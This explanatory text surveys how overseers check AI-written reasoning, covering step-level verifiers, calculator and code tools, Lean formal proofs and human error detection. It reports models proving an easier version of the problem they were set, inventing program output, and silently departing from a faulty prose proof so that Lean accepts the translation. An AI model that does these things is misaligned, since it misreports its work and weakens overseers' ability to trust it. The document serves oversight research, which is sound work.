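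In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that verifiers were less accurate on error-free chains when they judged each step than when they judged the whole chain once, and less accurate still when they wrote out reasoning about each step. The researchers suggested that every extra query gave the verifier another chance to report a mistake that wasn't there.

Yeadon and colleagues showed verifiers one step at a time and hid the later ones, as would happen if a monitor had to stop a model before it finished. The average rate at which verifiers found the wrong step fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged only 3.3%. If those solutions averaged ten steps, Fable 5 raised about one false alarm per 300 steps. At that rate, it would flag 29% of sound 100-step chains and 74% of sound 400-step chains.

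Long chains also make localisation worse if the overseer treats the first flagged step as the location of the error. Suppose the only error is in step 212 and the verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. The verifier then has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of the 211 correct steps before it reaches the error, so its first flag would be on the right step at most 12% of the time.

The full list of flagged steps is much more useful than the first flag alone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a 400-step chain produces about four false alarms, so the director might have five steps to check instead of 400. That is manageable in ten minutes, provided the verifier continues past its first alarm and flags step 212, the wrong step.

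## Handing the arithmetic to a calculator or a program

A verifier may miss an error such as 12 × 7,500 = 60,000. A calculator always gets this product right, so developers let language models pass their arithmetic to ordinary software. The model writes a calculation in a format that the software recognises. The software pauses the model, works out the result and inserts it into the chain of reasoning, and the model then continues. This removes most arithmetic errors, but the model still chooses what to calculate, so it can still set up the wrong calculation.

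### Calculator marks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of 8,500 grade-school problems, describes an early way to give a model a calculator. The researchers marked calculations in the worked solutions by putting the expression and its result, such as 4*2=8, between double angle brackets. During training, these marks were ordinary text. During testing, whenever the model wrote an expression inside the brackets, a short program evaluated it and replaced the model's result.

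Their sample solutions include mistakes that the calculator couldn't prevent. In one problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools and can buy 100 books for $500, so each school gets 1,800 books. All four sample solutions began by dividing 27,000 by 500, and the calculator correctly returned 54. Three treated this as 54 books, when it is 54 sets of 100. The fourth wrote it down as "5400$ per book".

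In another sample, the model had to solve 5x = 100 and put only the number 25 between the brackets, so the calculator returned 25. Likewise, if the model marked only the figure 60,000 in step 3 of the machine chain, the calculator would return 60,000.

### Writing the solution as a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write its whole solution as a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. The gain was much larger when they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. The model then solved 61.2% of the problems with programs, compared with 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's chain of thought was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so its mistakes were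 mostly in the arithmetic.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed a similar method and compared it with a calculator. On GSM8K, adding a calculator to a chain of thought raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, while writing a program raised it to 71.6%. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when the model had to use variable names like a, b and c instead of meaningful ones. Meaningful names also help an overseer, who is more likely to question "months = 8" than "b = 8".

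### Tools in current reasoning models

Leading models now solve nearly all grade-school problems without tools, so these gains are mainly of historical interest. Tools still help on harder problems. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights to run code while it reasons, up to 128 times per problem. The model scored 89.2% on the 2025 AIME without the tool and 99.2% with it. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, it scored 71.0% without the tool and 82.5% with it. It used code less for exact arithmetic than for exploration, such as working out small cases to find a pattern. Code can also shorten a chain of reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that one method used 30–50% fewer tokens with competitive accuracy, which would leave an overseer less to read.

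Access to a tool is not enough by itself. Before this training, offering Python to the 30-billion-weight model lowered its BeyondAIME score from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though it made almost no calls. In one counting problem, its written reasoning led to 2420/32 = 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count is a whole number. The model then wrote a program that used the same flawed assumptions and rounded the result down to 75. That looked like a possible answer, but the correct one was 88.

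Cheng and colleagues also found that a smaller model trained only on examples with tools sometimes wrote programs when it had no tool and made up their output. An overseer should therefore get program results from the software's log, not from the model's text.

### The machine chain as a program

If the model had written its advice about the machine as code, the code might have looked like this:

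```
monthly_maintenance = 7500
months = 8
yearly_maintenance = monthly_maintenance * months
net_saving = 40000 * 7.50 - yearly_maintenance
annuity_factor = sum(1 / 1.08**year for year in range(1, 7))
gain = net_saving * annuity_factor - 1000000
```

The computer returns a gain of $109,491, the same wrong figure as in the original chain. Changing 8 to 12 gives the correct loss of $29,195. (In Python, range(1, 7) stops at 6, so the annuity factor does cover six years, though a reader who doesn't program could easily take it for seven.)

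The program does improve on the prose by giving the 8 its own line, whereas the original chain never showed the multiplication behind the $60,000. The director can skip the sums and check only the inputs and how the program combines them. But the model could also have written yearly_maintenance = 60000, which would hide the multiplication again. Formal proof extends automatic checking from sums to every inference.

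Several kinds of error survive even when every sum is right. Each of these would reverse the advice:

| Kind of error | Example | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong quantity | Multiplies the monthly bill by 8 | $109,491 |
| Wrong unit | Treats $7,500 as the yearly bill | $352,192 |
| Wrong formula | Multiplies the net saving by six years and ignores interest | $260,000 |
| Misread input | Reads the monthly bill as $5,700 | $70,659 |
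| Result copied wrongly | The program returns 90,000 and the model continues with $9,000 | $345,258 |
| Result ignored | The program returns 90,000 and the model continues with $60,000 | $109,491 |

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small model made such errors when it answered questions about images. An AI judge found that the model used the results of its programs correctly 41.9% of the time on one set of mathematics questions and 58.5% on another. Training on examples with more reasoning before each tool call raised these figures to 71.3% and 84.2%. Even then, the model chose a suitable tool and gave it suitable inputs in only 35.5% and 65.6% of calls, respectively. In one case, an earlier version wrote a program that divided by 540, the revenue from 4G alone, instead of 815, the total for all four generations of mobile network. The model has only 7 billion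 weights, so leading models probably make these errors much less often.

### Four cheap checks

An overseer can look for set-up errors with quick mechanical checks. Unit analysis follows the units through a calculation. A bounds check asks whether a figure lies in a possible range. Substitution puts a result back into the relation it came from, and recomputation reaches the same figure by another route. Whether they catch step 3 depends on how the director applies them:

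| Check | A version that misses the error | A version that catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | Savings and maintenance are both in dollars a year | $60,000 a year / $7,500 a month = 8 months a year |
| Bounds | $60,000 lies between zero and the $300,000 saving | Ten months already cost $75,000 |
| Substitution | $1,109,491 / 4.62288 = $240,000, as in step 4 | $60,000 / 12 = $5,000, not $7,500 |
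| Another route | $60,000 is $1.50 a unit, and 40,000 × ($7.50 − $1.50) = $240,000 | ($25,000 − $7,500) × 12 = $210,000 |

(The $25,000 in the last row is the monthly saving, $300,000 / 12.)

The versions that miss the error either start from figures in the chain that already contain it or test only whether the $60,000 is plausible. The others catch it by going back to the firm's monthly bill and using the fact that a year has twelve months. The bounds check takes the least work of these, because multiplying by ten is easy.

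Other errors require different checks. Comparing unit labels would catch a program that subtracted $7,500 a month from $300,000 a year. Discounting each year's saving separately would expose the formula that ignores interest. If the model misread the bill as $5,700 at the start, the calculation could pass all four checks, and only comparing the figure with the firm's records would reveal the mistake.

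Having the model run these checks itself does not always help. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked a model with 4 billion weights to run at least two checks on each of its answers, such as testing units and bounds or solving the problem another way, and to change an answer only if a check failed. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 93.4%, because the model corrected 1.25% of its answers but changed another 1.25% from right to wrong. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 76.5% to 72.3%.

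On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose much more with the checks, from 59.0% to 75.5%. But many of the first attempts had run out of tokens, and allowing a longer first attempt was enough to raise accuracy to 76.0%. Dip and colleagues did not measure the four kinds of check separately. Their results support having software run the arithmetic in a check and keeping the original answer for comparison.

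### Medical calculations

Medicine provides more detailed evidence because doctors use standard formulas, so researchers can grade each stage of a calculation. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests models by having them read a patient's notes and calculate a result, such as a kidney function estimate, that a doctor would get from one of 55 medical calculators. The paper separates errors in recalling the formula, extracting values from the notes and doing the arithmetic, and counts only the earliest error in each answer.

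Standard scoring checks only the final answer. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated questions and graded the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Errors hidden by final-answer scoring probably don't account for the whole drop, because the new grading was also stricter about precision, while the original test accepted many answers within 5% of the correct one.

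They also measured how code and a supplied formula changed the errors Llama 3.1 8B made on the remaining 940 questions. An answer could contain more than one error.

| Kind of error | Chain of thought | Code only | Formula only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
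| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |

Code removed almost four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but no formula errors, and the model took more wrong values from the notes. An AI judge classified the errors and agreed with medical experts 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of error, so small differences may not mean much. But the overall accuracy figures also suggest that code doesn't make up for a missing formula. Removing the formula from the complete system cut its accuracy from 64.7% to 25.6%, while removing the code cut it only to 53.1%.

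*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) likewise reports that errors in formulas and rules were typically the most common before training. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced them and also reduced extraction and arithmetic errors.

More recent models also benefit from having the formula. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% by adding the formula to the question. GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong under the best instructions. If GPT-5.2 could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be about 95%.

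Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and extracting values for 3 to 5. These estimates are rough, partly because GLM-4.6V may have been using Python before it received the formulas.

The same audit found more than 20 errors in the test's own calculators, some of which had produced wrong reference answers. A misspelled variable name gave patients with liver disease zero points for the condition. Another calculator multiplied by a unit conversion factor when it should have divided. Of the 58 questions that GPT-5.2 still got wrong, the audit attributed 19 to faulty reference answers or scoring and 10 to ambiguity. A program can therefore make the same mistake for every patient without producing an error message, and a model that calculates correctly will then appear wrong.

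### Financial calculations

The results in finance are similar, though they come from older models. Chen and colleagues used FinQA, a set of questions about the text and tables in company reports. With Codex, writing a program instead of a chain of thought raised accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5%. The gain was larger than on school problems, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to miscalculations with large numbers. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 74.0%.

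They then examined 198 numerical questions from TAT-QA, another financial test, on which Codex's programs had been marked wrong. In 47% of cases, the program used wrong values, such as a figure from the wrong part of a table. In 33% the method was wrong, in 15% both were, and in 5% the answer was right. Running the code more accurately would not have fixed any of these mistakes, though current models should make fewer of them.

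### Trust in a computed figure

A director who sees that a program produced the $109,491 may trust it more than a figure in a paragraph. That trust is justified for the multiplication but not for the 8. The medical and financial studies tested models, not readers, so they don't show how often people make this mistake. An experiment could give some finance directors the original chain and others the program with months = 8, then compare how many in each group find the error. Directors given the program might find it more often, even if they trust the program more, because the program shows the 8 and the original chain doesn't.

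## Checking long proofs in prose and in formal language

A calculator can check the arithmetic in a chain of reasoning, but most steps in a mathematical proof are inferences from one statement to another, which a calculator can't check. AI models now write proofs more than a hundred pages long. People and AI verifiers can read such a proof as prose, or someone can translate it into a formal language so that a program can check every inference.

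### A sign error and a missing bar

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Liu (2026) adds in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts within days, and that about half of the 722 were unverified at release.

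A report of an error in an earlier set of results turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, included a theorem about quantum games. Two players who share an entangled quantum state but can't communicate play n copies of a game at once. If they can't be sure of winning one copy, their chance of winning all n shrinks exponentially as n grows. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reported in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* that the proof of one lemma contained a reversed condition.

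The lemma selects a small set of copies such that players who win all of them will win a typical remaining copy with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure should continue while the average chance of *losing* a remaining copy is above δ. Some copy must then have a losing chance above δ, and the procedure adds it to the set. In the condition that Sienicki and Sienicki read, the procedure continued while the average chance of *winning* was above δ. In their counterexample, the players win both of two copies 95% of the time and lose both otherwise. With δ = 0.1, the procedure has to continue, because 0.95 is above 0.1. But each copy's losing chance is only 0.05, so there is no copy to add.

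The reasoning behind the objection was correct, but so was the printed lemma. A bar over the symbol for winning changed its meaning to losing, and the bar was lost when software extracted the text from the PDF. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection and now argue that reviewers should keep withdrawn objections on record, with the reason for withdrawing them.

This false alarm included an exact line reference, an explanation of the supposed mistake and a counterexample, which made it more convincing than most. An overseer who receives an alarm like this should first compare the quoted line with the original page, particularly if the verifier worked from extracted text.

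### Where AI-written proofs fail

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research problems and found the same faults recurring. The models invented theorems or misquoted real ones, and a high percentage of their citations had one of these faults unless a separate agent checked them. They gave routine steps too much detail and skipped the hardest ones with words such as "clearly". They also changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption, and proved the easier version. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last can miss this change, because every step may be sound.

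QED, the system that An and colleagues built in response, has one agent compare the problem statement word by word and check the citations before another goes through the steps. In one configuration, its verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. With so few cases, the true share of bad proofs among those it passes could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

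First Proof has become a common source of test problems. It consists of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their own current research and released in February 2026. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on such problems as "hard to establish without expert review". Researchers can use the experts' verdicts to test whether an AI verifier can do some of this review.

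### Making the verifier write out each step

A verifier that reads a whole proof at once may accept a confident passage about mathematics it doesn't know. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, makes the verifier rewrite each step in more detail instead. The longer version must reach the same conclusion by the same route and list everything it relies on. Sun writes the requirement for a step with conclusion a as

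Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

Γ contains statements from the proof, such as earlier results and assumptions still in force. Σ contains theorems from elsewhere, and the verifier must prove or precisely cite each one. T contains routine logic and algebra. The formula means that a follows from Γ and Σ using T.

Each step starts as open. The verifier marks it verified once the longer version is complete and has a source for every outside theorem. It marks a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement, and a second look confirms that the fault is more than a quibble. It accepts the proof only if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

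In the machine chain, this method would expose the missing multiplication. The verifier would have to write down the number of months used to convert $7,500 a month to a yearly figure. Twelve months would give $90,000, which contradicts step 3, and the number eight would have no source.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from the First Proof problems, ten of them flawed. A verifier that checked each proof as a whole found the errors in eight of the ten, while the step-level verifier rejected all ten. The two flawed proofs that the whole-proof verifier missed made false mathematical claims that looked rigorous, in an area where the model's knowledge was weak.

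The verifier also failed to verify three of the eleven sound proofs. One of these concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, which describes continuous symmetries. Specialists assume such a subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The verifier had only the general definition, which doesn't guarantee linearity, so it did not assume this and couldn't complete the step.

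Sun treats such rejections as a sign of rigour, which is fair in this case because the proof left the assumption unstated. But an expert still has to spend time reviewing a rejected proof. If the verifier names the open step, a specialist can easily resolve the rejection by stating the convention in a sentence. The perfect score is weak evidence about how many errors the method would miss in general, because the test included only ten flawed proofs.

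### Proposing errors and testing them

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. The second agent's task should be easier, because it has to answer one narrow question rather than search the whole proof.

The proposer splits the proof in two, then splits each half again, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part. It always receives the full text, since a passage can look wrong out of context. The validator then takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it 16 times as substantial, minor or not real. An error's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts, and the proof's score is the highest of its errors' scores. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a set threshold.

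The researchers set the threshold for AI attempts at hard open problems, where most candidate proofs are flawed and discarding a rare sound one is a serious loss. They therefore limit the share of sound proofs that OSVerify may reject, to 5% in the table, and then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible. The comparison method, voting, has the same model judge the whole solution 16 times.

| Test set | Flawed solutions rejected by voting | By OSVerify | By OSVerify with a trained validator |
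| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

All of these results use gpt-oss-120b, an open model that the researchers chose because it is too weak to solve many of the problems itself. They selected each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test, so a new batch might exceed the 5% limit.

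The effect on an expert's workload follows from a short formula. If p is the share of candidates that are sound, R the share of flawed ones rejected and F the share of sound ones rejected, then the number of proofs the expert reads for each sound one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − F)]

Suppose one candidate in twenty is sound and F is 5%. Without a verifier, the expert reads 20 proofs for each sound one. On research-level problems, voting reduces this to 13.8, OSVerify to 9.4 and the trained version to 8.5. The last two save more than half of the reading, but most of the proofs that reach the expert are still flawed.

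Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with leading models on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found nontrivial mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision, but the errors could mislead anyone who reused a faulty lemma.

In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for more than 50 years. The human authors and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. Liu's account indicates that OSVerify succeeded because of its procedure rather than a better model, since it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than the models used in the 12 rounds (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra). However, Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose these examples to show its strengths. The examples show that OSVerify can find errors that repeated reading misses,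 but they don't show how often it does so.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses a model to check whether the errors a verifier reports are real, but it uses the result to train the verifier. OSVerify checks the errors reported in each new proof, so the overseer benefits even if the proposer often raises false alarms.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, use a very short theorem as an illustration. Written out in full, it takes three lines:

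```
theorem eq_implies_le (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : a ≤ b := by
  apply Nat.le_of_eq
  exact h
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and an assumption named h, that a equals b. The claim to be proved, that a is at most b, follows the last colon. The second line applies a theorem from Lean's library, that if two numbers are equal, the first is at most the second, which leaves a = b to prove. The third line uses h to prove it.

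The commands in the second and third lines build a complete proof, usually a much longer one, in a more basic notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference in that proof follows one of a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the commands, and whether they came from insight or from trial and error. If h had been the weaker assumption that a is at most b + 1, the third line would have failed, and Lean would have reported the line and the claim it couldn't match.

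Lean is very good at locating errors in formal proofs. If a writer puts the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, Lean checks everything else and lists the gap. Chen and colleagues built a system, MathEye, that replaces each failing part of an AI-written proof with "sorry", works out which gaps matter most, and asks a mathematician about those in ordinary language. It completed 28 of 30 problems, compared with 9 for five fully automatic systems combined. But the mathematician's "yes" can enter the proof as an assumption, so a mistaken answer can make the result false.

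### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Liu reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, instead of a conventional paper. A person who read one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost twelve years to read it all.

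A prose proof of 17 million lines would be hopeless to check. If each line had a 99.9999% chance of being right and errors were independent, the proof would contain 17 errors on average, and the chance of it having none would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a proof if any line fails, so errors can't accumulate unseen. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

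Nobody had to understand the proof to establish that it was correct, but a shorter proof is easier to understand. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed a later version with 76,000 lines, which would take about 106 hours to read at five seconds a line.

### What people still have to trust

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can contain bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept an invalid proof. One such bug could in principle make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The remedy is to fix the kernel and recheck existing proofs, and only those that relied on the bug should fail. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel also helps, since both are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The risk of error is small compared with that of a long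 prose proof, because the kernel is short and every Lean user depends on it.

The formal statement is a more likely source of trouble, because Lean checks only the statement it receives. Step 3 of the machine chain could become this:

```
example : 8 * 7500 = 60000 := rfl
```

Lean accepts this line, in which "rfl" makes it work out both sides and compare them. It would reject the same line with 12 in place of 8, but it cannot use the fact that a year has twelve months unless somebody includes that in the statement.

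Definitions can also mislead. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 970,805 − 1,000,000 comes out as 0. If somebody defined the gain on the machine this way, Lean would accept a valid proof that buying it can never lose money. A director who bought the machine only because the result was labeled "formally verified" would lose $29,195.

To trust a formal result, an overseer has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that no "sorry" or unexpected assumption remains. Lean can list the assumptions automatically. The statement and its definitions are usually a tiny part of the whole, which makes formal proof practical for an overseer with little time.

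The overseer also has to compare the formal statement with the claim that people are relying on. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem in the code from the theorem in the manuscript and from the result as advertised. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, shows why the comparison is needed. It established that a solution can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu points out that the Millennium Prize question concerns the equations without such a force. A reader who took the news for an answer to that question would have been wrong, even though the formal proof was correct.

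### A proved theorem and an unverified text

The Navier–Stokes result consists of a long prose paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics into formal language. In one, an AI model receives a formal statement and a prose proof and must produce any Lean proof of the statement. In the other, it must translate the text itself, so that each lemma and argument in the code corresponds to one in the prose.

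Success at the first task doesn't imply success at the second, as one of their examples makes clear. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The inequality is true, but the prose proof they wrote for it wrongly factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the left side is 1, but this product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result.

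The model had repaired the error in its Lean translation, but the prose was still wrong. This is likely whenever acceptance by Lean is the only measure of success. The model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and if the original argument is false, the translation has to depart from it to be accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The nearest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves less. The two arguments add up different infinite series:

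Paper: Σ 1/(1 + |k|)³

Lean: Σ 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴

The sums run over all pairs of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Any power above 2 makes such a sum finite, so the paper's series converges and the difference gives no reason to think its lemma is false. In another case, a bound on the effect of pressure, the code uses a different formula and a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. Liu describes their objection as a question of whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but their examples concern the proof's intermediate steps. These differences don't matter to someone who needs only the theorem, but they do to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in another proof, because the Lean code doesn't support that version.

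They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. This rules out a translator that works perfectly on every text, but a person or a model can still compare one particular lemma with its translation, as they did themselves with help from GPT-6 Astra.

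People are likely to extend their trust from a formally verified theorem to the prose proof. The August theorem on quantum games addressed a problem that Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", but still expected to need time to digest the argument. That presumption is sensible for the theorem. For the steps of the prose, though, a formal proof is like a reference answer in that it confirms the conclusion, and AI verifiers flag fewer errors when they believe the conclusion is right.

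### Keeping a record of the repairs

Translation can reveal errors in the prose if the translators record each place where they had to depart from it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports on a long proof from quantum computing theory and records the gaps in numbered notes. The published theorem required a quantity k to be at least md, the product of two other parameters, but a later stage of the proof needs k to be at least 400md. A typographical error had changed the condition, which affected every step that relied on it. The conclusion holds once the condition is corrected. If the translators had written 400md into the code without noting the change, the formal proof would have passed, but readers of the paper would still have had the wrong theorem.

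*KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean and AI agents to check proofs in statistics papers. Its developers tested it on three results whose authors had later publicly corrected a proof, giving it the earlier versions without mentioning the corrections. In one paper, it found two small errors in edge cases. For example, one proof concluded that a quantity lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the theorem allows it to be 0. The theorems still hold despite these errors, which remained after the authors' correction.

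### Using Lean to find an error in prose

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proof to find the first error in a prose proof. This requires Lean to check the step the writer took, rather than a different way of reaching the same conclusion. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't establish b, which may be false.

FaithSieve therefore breaks each step into smaller moves and records the current assumptions and remaining goals before and after each move. A language model scores how suspicious each move looks. Formal checking takes a lot of computation, so the system concentrates on the earliest move that scores above 0.6 and a few moves before it. It writes down what each of these moves must establish, for instance that the cases cover every possibility when the proof splits into cases.

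Next, the system translates this requirement into Lean and scores the translation for faithfulness:

S = √(P × C) × H

P is the share of the assumptions that the translation preserves, C is the share of the conclusion that it preserves, and H is an overall judgment that covers faults such as a reversed implication. All three lie between 0 and 1. If S is too low, the system revises the translation and tries again. A successful Lean proof counts as evidence only if the translation is faithful enough.

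Suppose FaithSieve translated step 3 of the machine chain as 8 × 7,500 = 60,000. Lean would accept it. But the step rests on two assumptions, a bill of $7,500 a month and a period of one year, and the translation keeps only the first, so P would be 0.5. With C at 1 and H at 0.5, S would be about 0.35, and the system should discard the proof. A faithful translation would use twelve months, and the calculation would show that the step is false.

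Wang and colleagues compared FaithSieve running on GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly. They counted an answer as correct if it identified the exact first error or correctly stated that the proof had none.

| Test set | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 olympiad-style proofs | 72.29% | 81.43% |
| 200 university-level proofs | 75.0% | 84.5% |

FaithSieve got 32 more of the olympiad-style proofs right than the direct reading did, and 19 more of the university-level ones. It also divided the proofs more finely and used more computation, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from Lean. A language model judges whether each translation is faithful, and a mistaken judgment can let an unfaithful proof count as evidence. An overseer can check that judgment more easily than the whole proof by comparing the prose claim with its formal translation and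 looking for a missing assumption.

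## Spending a small amount of human checking time

Every check described so far leaves a person something to read, such as a flagged step, a list of inputs or a formal statement. A reader with ten minutes has to reach the wrong step and then notice the mistake in it. People often fail to notice the mistake even when they have plenty of time.

### How many errors people notice

Some of the best evidence comes from spreadsheets, which resemble chains of reasoning because each formula uses results from earlier cells. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people looked for errors in spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors. People get 95% to 99% of cells right when they write them, so they are far better at avoiding errors than at finding them.

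*Thinking is Bad* (2008) describes several experiments in which participants looked at every formula and still found only 50% to 60% of the planted errors, so skipped cells don't explain the low detection rate.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used errors that people had made naturally. Business students had built income forecasts from a written description, and 44 of their spreadsheets contained 97 errors. The researchers counted an error only in the cell where it began, not in later cells that inherited it. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 56% of the errors overall, with rates of 69% for slips such as typing mistakes and 48% for mistakes in planning the calculation. Two automatic checkers,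 one of them built into Excel, usefully flagged an error in about one of every 200 opportunities.

Some errors are much harder to notice than others. In an experiment by Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience inspected a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. The easiest error to catch was a formula that left out a variable, which 58% of them noticed. Only 38% noticed a formula that added when it should have multiplied, and 32% noticed a mistyped figure in the data. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports detection rates close to 90% only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas.

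It is less clear how much experience helps. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 13 professionals and 34 students checked a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. But *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users caught no more errors than inexperienced ones.

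One of the errors in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet resembles the $60,000 in step 3 of the machine chain. A formula compared costs with a limit of 7,000 instead of the 70,000 given in the sheet's instructions. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Recordings of their activity showed that nearly all the professionals had checked the cell twice. Those who corrected the error spent about 14 seconds on the first visit, and those who missed it spent only slightly less. Thirteen professionals is a small sample, but the recordings show that a reader can look at a wrong number without noticing the error.

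Additional readers help less than one might expect because people, like AI checkers, tend to miss the same errors. If three students each caught 58% of errors independently, together they would catch 93%, but when Bishop and McDaid combined the results of every possible group of three, the average was 81%.

People do about as well on chains of reasoning written by AI. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 university students on four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school problems. Those who read the solutions as plain text, with no time limit, correctly identified the step containing the error 66.1% of the time. A director reading a long valuation under pressure would probably do worse.

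### Whether reading the reasoning helps

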